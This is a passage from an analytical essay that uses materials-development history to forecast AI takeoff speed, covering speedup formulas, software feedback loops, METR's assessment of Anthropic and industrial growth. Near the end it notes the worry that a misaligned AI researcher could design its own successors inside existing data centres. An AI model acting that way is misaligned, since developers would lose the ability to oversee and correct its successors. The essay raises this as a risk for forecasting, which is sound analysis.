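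The low figure for development matches what companies reported for ICME. The middle figure assumes that automated synthesis and better predictions halve the time, mostly by avoiding failed rounds, while the longest tests take as long as before. That figure is higher than Anthropic's economists estimate for chemistry with today's AI. The high figure requires robots that can make most kinds of material, and short tests that reliably predict the results of long ones. *AI4X Roadmap*, in which Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025) collect researchers' views on AI in many sciences, calls for AI that designs materials people can make, which suggests that this problem is still unsolved.

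In manufacturing, the experts expected better infrastructure to give a speedup of 1.4. For a speedup of 2.5, companies would have to make a routine of skipping trial batches, which GE did for one turbine-blade alloy, and suppliers would have to invest before they have firm orders. The low figure for deployment applies if customers keep their present timetables. The high figure applies if they accept predicted data in place of many tests and AI also speeds up the design of the products that will use the material.

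The middle case works out as

*S* = 10.1 ÷ (2.6/5 + 3.0/2 + 2.0/1.4 + 2.5/1.2) = 10.1 ÷ 5.53 = 1.8

The range therefore runs from 1.2 to 3.6. If the four inputs varied independently, they would seldom all be low or all be high, and a narrower range of about 1.4 to 2.4 would be reasonable. But better AI would probably raise all four together, so the wider range seems safer. The low end matches what companies reported for the older tools, and the high end is slightly above the figure for GE's best alloys. In the middle case, an average project in the 2030s would go almost as well as the most successful past projects.

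Someone who expects Amodei's "powerful AI" by 2028 should lean towards the high column or past it, since it is not a hard limit. But manufacturing and deployment take just over two years in that column, so even instant design and development would raise the speedup only to 4.9.

The same inputs also give an estimate of output, which is closer to what Amodei predicts. If each stage costs as much per year as it does now, and projects succeed as often as RTI's experts expected with better infrastructure, a fixed budget would deliver about twice as many materials in the middle case. A larger budget would deliver more, and cheap, effective AI might well attract more funding.

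### Which input matters most

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the other three at their middle values.

| Input changed | End-to-end speedup with the low value | End-to-end speedup with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| Development | 1.55 | 2.18 |
| Manufacturing | 1.71 | 2.06 |
| Deployment | 1.70 | 2.15 |

The guess for development affects the forecast most. The guesses for design differ by a factor of ten, far more than any of the others, but design already takes only half a year in the middle case, so there is little time left to save. Evidence on how quickly laboratories can make and test materials is therefore more useful to a forecaster than arguments about how well AI can propose them.

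The end-to-end speedup also depends on the material. With the stage times of Ferrium M54, the same inputs give a speedup of 1.1 to 3.0, with a middle estimate of 1.6. Manufacturing is the most important input in this case, and changing it alone moves the speedup from 1.4 to 2.1. An ordinary plastic that needs little qualification would probably have a larger speedup than either material.

### Mistakes to avoid

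The easiest mistake is to count an adjustment twice. RTI's experts described how long projects took in 2018, when companies already used CALPHAD and other models. Those times already reflect whatever the older tools saved, so multiplying the middle estimate of 1.8 by another 1.25 for "computing in general" would wrongly raise it to almost 2.3. Pessimists can make the same mistake in the other direction. The figures for manufacturing and deployment are low because past promises fell short, so cutting 1.8 to 1.4 because "these promises never come true" uses the same evidence twice.

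Another mistake is to treat an unscored promise as a failed one. Of the six promises in the reference class, only Symyx's can be compared with a delivered speedup, which fell well short. The other five are unmeasured, unproven or not yet due. One clear miss is much weaker evidence against AI than six would be, but the five unscored promises are no reason for optimism, since they don't count as partial successes.

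### Signs that should change the estimate

An estimate like this is useful only if people revise it. The signs in the next table all concern work that was slow or uncertain in the historical record. The thresholds are judgements informed by today's figures.

| What to watch | Check by | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of whether models can design useful evaluations | End of 2027 | METR's staff judge at least a quarter useful | They still judge none useful |
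| At least 30 predicted compounds, listed in advance, that outsiders try to make | End of 2027 | 70% form as predicted | Fewer than 30% do |
| A repeat of the survey of scientists' backlogs | September 2028 | More scientists report a shrinking backlog than a growing one | More than half report a growing one |
| Median development time for at least ten AI-assisted materials, listed when they start | End of 2029 | It is under 1 year | It is over 2.5 years |
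| Production lots needed for the strictest aerospace design values, now ten | End of 2030 | The handbook accepts five or fewer, with predictions filling the gap | It still requires ten |
| Materials conceived in or after 2027 with AI and now in commercial use in a demanding product | End of 2030 for success, end of 2033 for failure | At least three are in use | None is |

The dates in the last row are based on the estimate, under which a project that starts in January 2027 would reach its first commercial use around October 2029 in the high case, mid-2032 in the middle case and early 2035 in the low case. The early signs are weaker evidence but arrive in time to be useful. The 70% threshold for predicted compounds is close to what Di Gianluca's filter would have achieved in hindsight, so it tests whether such a filter works on new candidates.

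Forecasters can put measured times directly into the formula. If the median development time turned out to be one year, for example, the middle estimate would rise from 1.8 to 2.0. They should record each change and the reason for it, so that others can check whether the evidence supports it.

Several popular numbers should not change the estimate. The number of predicted crystals will keep growing whether or not anyone makes them. The hours AI saves scientists matter only if they lead to more finished work. Expectations are even weaker evidence. OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% thought AI would bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this measures what they expect, not what has happened. Materials scientists in 2011 might well have given a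 similar answer about the MGI.

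## Applying the record to forecasts of takeoff speed

A takeoff forecast covers when AI will be able to do most AI research, how fast AI will improve after that, and how soon the physical world will change as a result. The materials record shows how long people have taken to go from knowing what to make to making it reliably and persuading customers to use it. A forecaster can therefore use the record for the parts of a takeoff that need new physical things, but not for the rest, including the date when AI can do most AI research.

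### Software, chips and industry

Takeoff forecasts rely on three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which make it better at finding more. In the chip loop, AI helps design and manufacture chips, which run more AI. In the industrial loop, AI directs the building of robots, factories and power plants, which help build more of the same.

| Loop | New materials needed | Physical tests needed | Building needed |
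|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None | Computer experiments, lasting from minutes to months | None while existing chips are enough |
| Chips | None for a new design on an existing production line, but often some for a new generation of transistors | Trial chips, then production trials | Factories and specialised machines, which take years |
| Industry | Few at first, if robots use familiar metals, magnets and batteries | Trials of each new machine, but few for copies of it | Nearly all of the work |

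The record applies most directly to new generations of chips. The experts RTI interviewed put the average time to market for new materials in computers and electronics at 12.5 years. The middle estimate given earlier, a 1.8-fold speedup for an average material, would cut that to about seven years. Chips would still improve in the meantime, because designers can do more with existing materials and materials conceived years ago will keep reaching the market.

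### Fifteen doublings of software

Software improvements get harder to find, so the software loop accelerates only if each improvement helps enough with finding the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the loop could accelerate. The test in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

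Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. It holds the number of chips fixed and assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. The results depend on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles, as well as on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

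Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it. So

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Suppose software used to double in efficiency every eight months, or 15 times in ten years, and AI cuts the next doubling to two months. The table shows how long 15 doublings would then take if software reaches no limit first.

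| *r* | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 years |
| 0.9 | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 15 months |

At 0.8, the loop starts at four times the old pace but soon slows. It takes more than ten years because the old pace depended on hiring more people and buying more chips, which this calculation leaves out.

According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research suggest that *r* could be below 1 but has a good chance of being higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that returns are high enough, but argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and calls for targeted experiments. The call for experiments seems right, since a small change in *r* makes the difference between a year and a decade. The materials record can't narrow the range for *r*, because experience with furnaces and test bars doesn't show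 how quickly easy improvements to algorithms run out.

### When researchers outnumber the chips

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. How much a shortage of chips would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Economists often use a formula like this:

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

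*R* is the rate of progress, *L* is research labour and *C* is computing for experiments. All three start at 1. The formula assumes that labour and computing have equal weights. At σ = 1 it becomes *R* = √(*L* × *C*), and at σ = 0.5 it is Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work cannot be sped up. The table shows what happens if labour grows but computing does not.

| σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
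|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |

There is no settled estimate of σ, so people argue about a related number, how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about 5 times as fast and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about 8. Anthropic had suggested a figure ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or roughly 40. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, researchers working ten times as fast would make progress 2.7 times as fast on Redwood's guess, but only 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's figure.

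Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes her own estimate of the labour speedup needed to double overall progress. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. With σ at 1, the required labour speedup is the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 for the present because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

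Their figure can be checked against the overall pace of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If staff really work 12 times as fast, the same power rule implies that doubling the pace would take about a 26-fold labour speedup, which is closer to Anthropic's figure than to Redwood's. But staff may well overestimate their speed, and a lower true figure would bring the result closer to Redwood's.

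The amount of code written is not a good measure of research speed either. A discussion of work by Thomas Kwa of METR describes how a company can test more product ideas when coding is easier, yet find good ones about as often as before. Symyx's customers and the A-Lab had a similar experience with samples.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and estimates how long it would take to reach AI that vastly outperforms people. The *Takeoff Forecast* focuses on an intelligence explosion over months or years that comes mainly from using computing more efficiently and involves no new materials.

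The group has revised its forecasts several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

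The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a formula simple enough to check by hand:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and *d* is the number of months it takes the part of uplift above 1 to double. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that *d* is 5, and that full automation comes at an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

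Three months later, METR's report surprised the group. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. All the contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

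These dates moved by several years in both directions within 12 months, which suggests that any one of them is also off by several years. But the latest date rests on better evidence, because it uses an outside assessment of a working laboratory as well as trends in test scores.

The AI Futures model includes some delays. Its August version added the time needed to retrain a model before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. Halstead, one of the modellers, corrected for this by capping the length of many simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has unknown steps that must happen in order. These numbers are guesses, but the minimum allows for the kind of delay that was usually left out of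 promises about faster materials discovery.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Software can improve without having much effect on the economy. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, more computing and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks. This raises output, some of which pays for more computing and research. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive. In a common textbook version, these costs rise with the square of how much a company builds in a year. Building ten chip factories in one year would then carry 100 times the adjustment cost of building one, or ten times as much per factory.

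Charles Jones, one of the economists who estimated that ideas are getting harder to find, argues that weak links limit growth. When production needs many different tasks and none can easily replace another, the tasks that improve least limit total output, even if others improve hugely. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), as in Amdahl's law, where *s* is the share of spending on tasks that AI makes free. If *s* is 30%, output rises by a factor of 1.43, then stops growing until AI can do other tasks. A company can face the same kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of code as a constraint now that Claude writes so much of it.

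The materials record supports Jones's view of what happens while important tasks remain slow, but it is weaker evidence about how long that will last. A weak link stops mattering once AI can do that task too, and an AI that could do every task, including physical work, would leave no weak links.

### Factories that build factories

*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, is about that physical work. At first, AI directs human workers, which the essay estimates could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The estimate combines workers who are twice as productive, organisations that are run three times as well, and twice as many manual workers, which multiply to 12, rounded to 10. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Nanotechnology might later allow even faster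 growth.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in industry than in software. One good reason is that copying a factory takes no new ideas, so it avoids the uncertainty about *r*. They also discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources would set.

Delays in construction would slow this loop without stopping it. Suppose a factory makes enough equipment each year for one more factory. If each new factory starts work at once, the number of factories doubles every year. If each needs an extra year of building and testing, the number grows as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, doubling about every 1.4 years. With three extra years, doubling takes about 2.1 years. A three-year delay, which is familiar to materials developers, would therefore only halve the speed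 of the loop, provided that each new factory is a copy of one that works.

The initial tenfold rise is the weakest part of the essay's estimate. Organisations run three times as well would still have to wait for customers, permits and suppliers. GE, for example, knew how to make titanium aluminide blades but waited seven years for an engine to use them in.

### Does slow materials development mean a slow takeoff?

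The argument for a slow takeoff is that a takeoff must change the physical world, which takes new materials, and a new material takes about ten years to reach the market. AI might cut that to between three and eight years, but by this argument a takeoff can't happen in less time than that.

The last step is the weak one because robots, data centres and power plants can use steel, copper, silicon and magnets that are already on sale. A country that wanted ten times as many robots would need far more of these materials but perhaps no new ones. Expanding the supply means opening mines and refineries, which is slow, but the materials record contains little about that. It mostly covers the first product of a new kind, so forecasts based on it would be too pessimistic about how quickly production of existing products can grow.

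Tests are also much faster in software research than in metallurgy. A researcher can score an idea on a small model in hours, while a creep test may take months. In this respect, software research is more like designing a wing for cruise than testing a drug. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, just as a recipe may fail in a bigger furnace, and a full training run occupies a data center for weeks or months. If retraining takes two months, a company can complete only six rounds a year, however fast its AI finds improvements, though this doesn't limit how much each round can gain.

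Money can buy parallel work, as it did when GE paid for 30 machines' worth of tests on a disk alloy. A government that builds 100 chip factories at once could finish them in about the same time as one, if it has enough builders and the suppliers can make enough of the specialised machines. It would get 100 times the output, but no sooner. Spending therefore increases the size of a takeoff more than it speeds up the first few years.

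Those who expect a slow takeoff can also reasonably reply that people benefit from AI only when they use it. This is true of medicines, aircraft and batteries, but less true of programming and office work, where a new model can reach customers as soon as the company releases it. Some of the dangers also don't depend on deployment. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies will let a misaligned AI researcher, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, design its own successors. That could happen entirely inside a company's existing data centres, so slow progress in materials is no reason to worry less about it.

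The inference therefore holds for products that need new materials, holds in part for new generations of chips, and fails for software.

### Where the software loop stands

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the most direct published figure for AI's share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share is doubtful, but any rating error would have to have grown a great deal in six months to explain the rise.

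If the 26% took people no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35. The estimate of 1.7 is higher, which makes sense if AI also helps with the work that people still lead. Both figures are consistent with a loop that has started but still depends on people.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the strength of METR's evidence. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The measured speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

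METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, as Mowshowitz points out. METR reports that the company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that matters most for a comparison with materials, where the bottlenecks became obvious only after the early steps had sped up.

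Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it is automated by the end of that year. The last part of that work may take longer to automate because it includes choosing which projects to pursue. Anthropic has tested a related skill by asking Claude to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that the share of cases in which Claude's choice held up against the human's rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This shows progress in judgement, though on an easier task than choosing a research programme.

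### A forecast with separate speeds

Suppose that AI can do nearly all AI research from January 2028, a little later than Lifland and colleagues expect. The table estimates how many years four things would then take.

| Result | At the old pace | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years' worth of progress in AI software | 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Ten years' worth of laboratory research | 10 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
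| An average new material, from intent to first use | 10.1 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| A tenfold rise in physical output | 78 | 40 | 13 | 3 |

The software row uses the earlier formula with *r* at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. It assumes that a doubling takes two months at the start and that software doesn't reach a limit.

For laboratory research, the calculation assumes that 40% of the work is physical, as Anthropic's economists found. In the middle case, thinking becomes 20 times faster and physical work 1.5 times faster:

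10 × (0.6/20 + 0.4/1.5) = 3.0 years

The slow case uses 5 and 1.1, and the fast case uses 100 and 4. The middle result is a speedup of 3.4, within the economists' range for materials science.

The materials row repeats the earlier estimate, though its fast figure deserves more weight with AI this capable.

The last row is the least certain. Output takes 78 years to rise tenfold at 3% annual growth and 40 years at 6%. The middle case uses Forethought's estimate that workers' productivity doubles over five years, but assumes that better organisation adds only 20% and that the number of workers stays the same. Output then grows 2.4-fold in five years, faster than any large country has sustained, and takes 13 years to rise tenfold. The fast case uses Forethought's full estimate, with "a few years" taken to mean three.

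In the middle case, software would make ten years' worth of progress by mid-2030, and laboratory research would do the same by January 2031. The first average material conceived after the start would reach a customer in mid-2033, and physical output would be ten times as high in 2041. This would be a fast takeoff if measured by software progress, but perhaps not if measured by physical output.

In every column, the ten years of software progress are complete before the first material conceived after January 2028 comes into use, assuming it takes the average time to develop. These new materials could therefore neither drive that progress nor delay it. They would begin to matter afterwards if better AI then depended on a new generation of chips.
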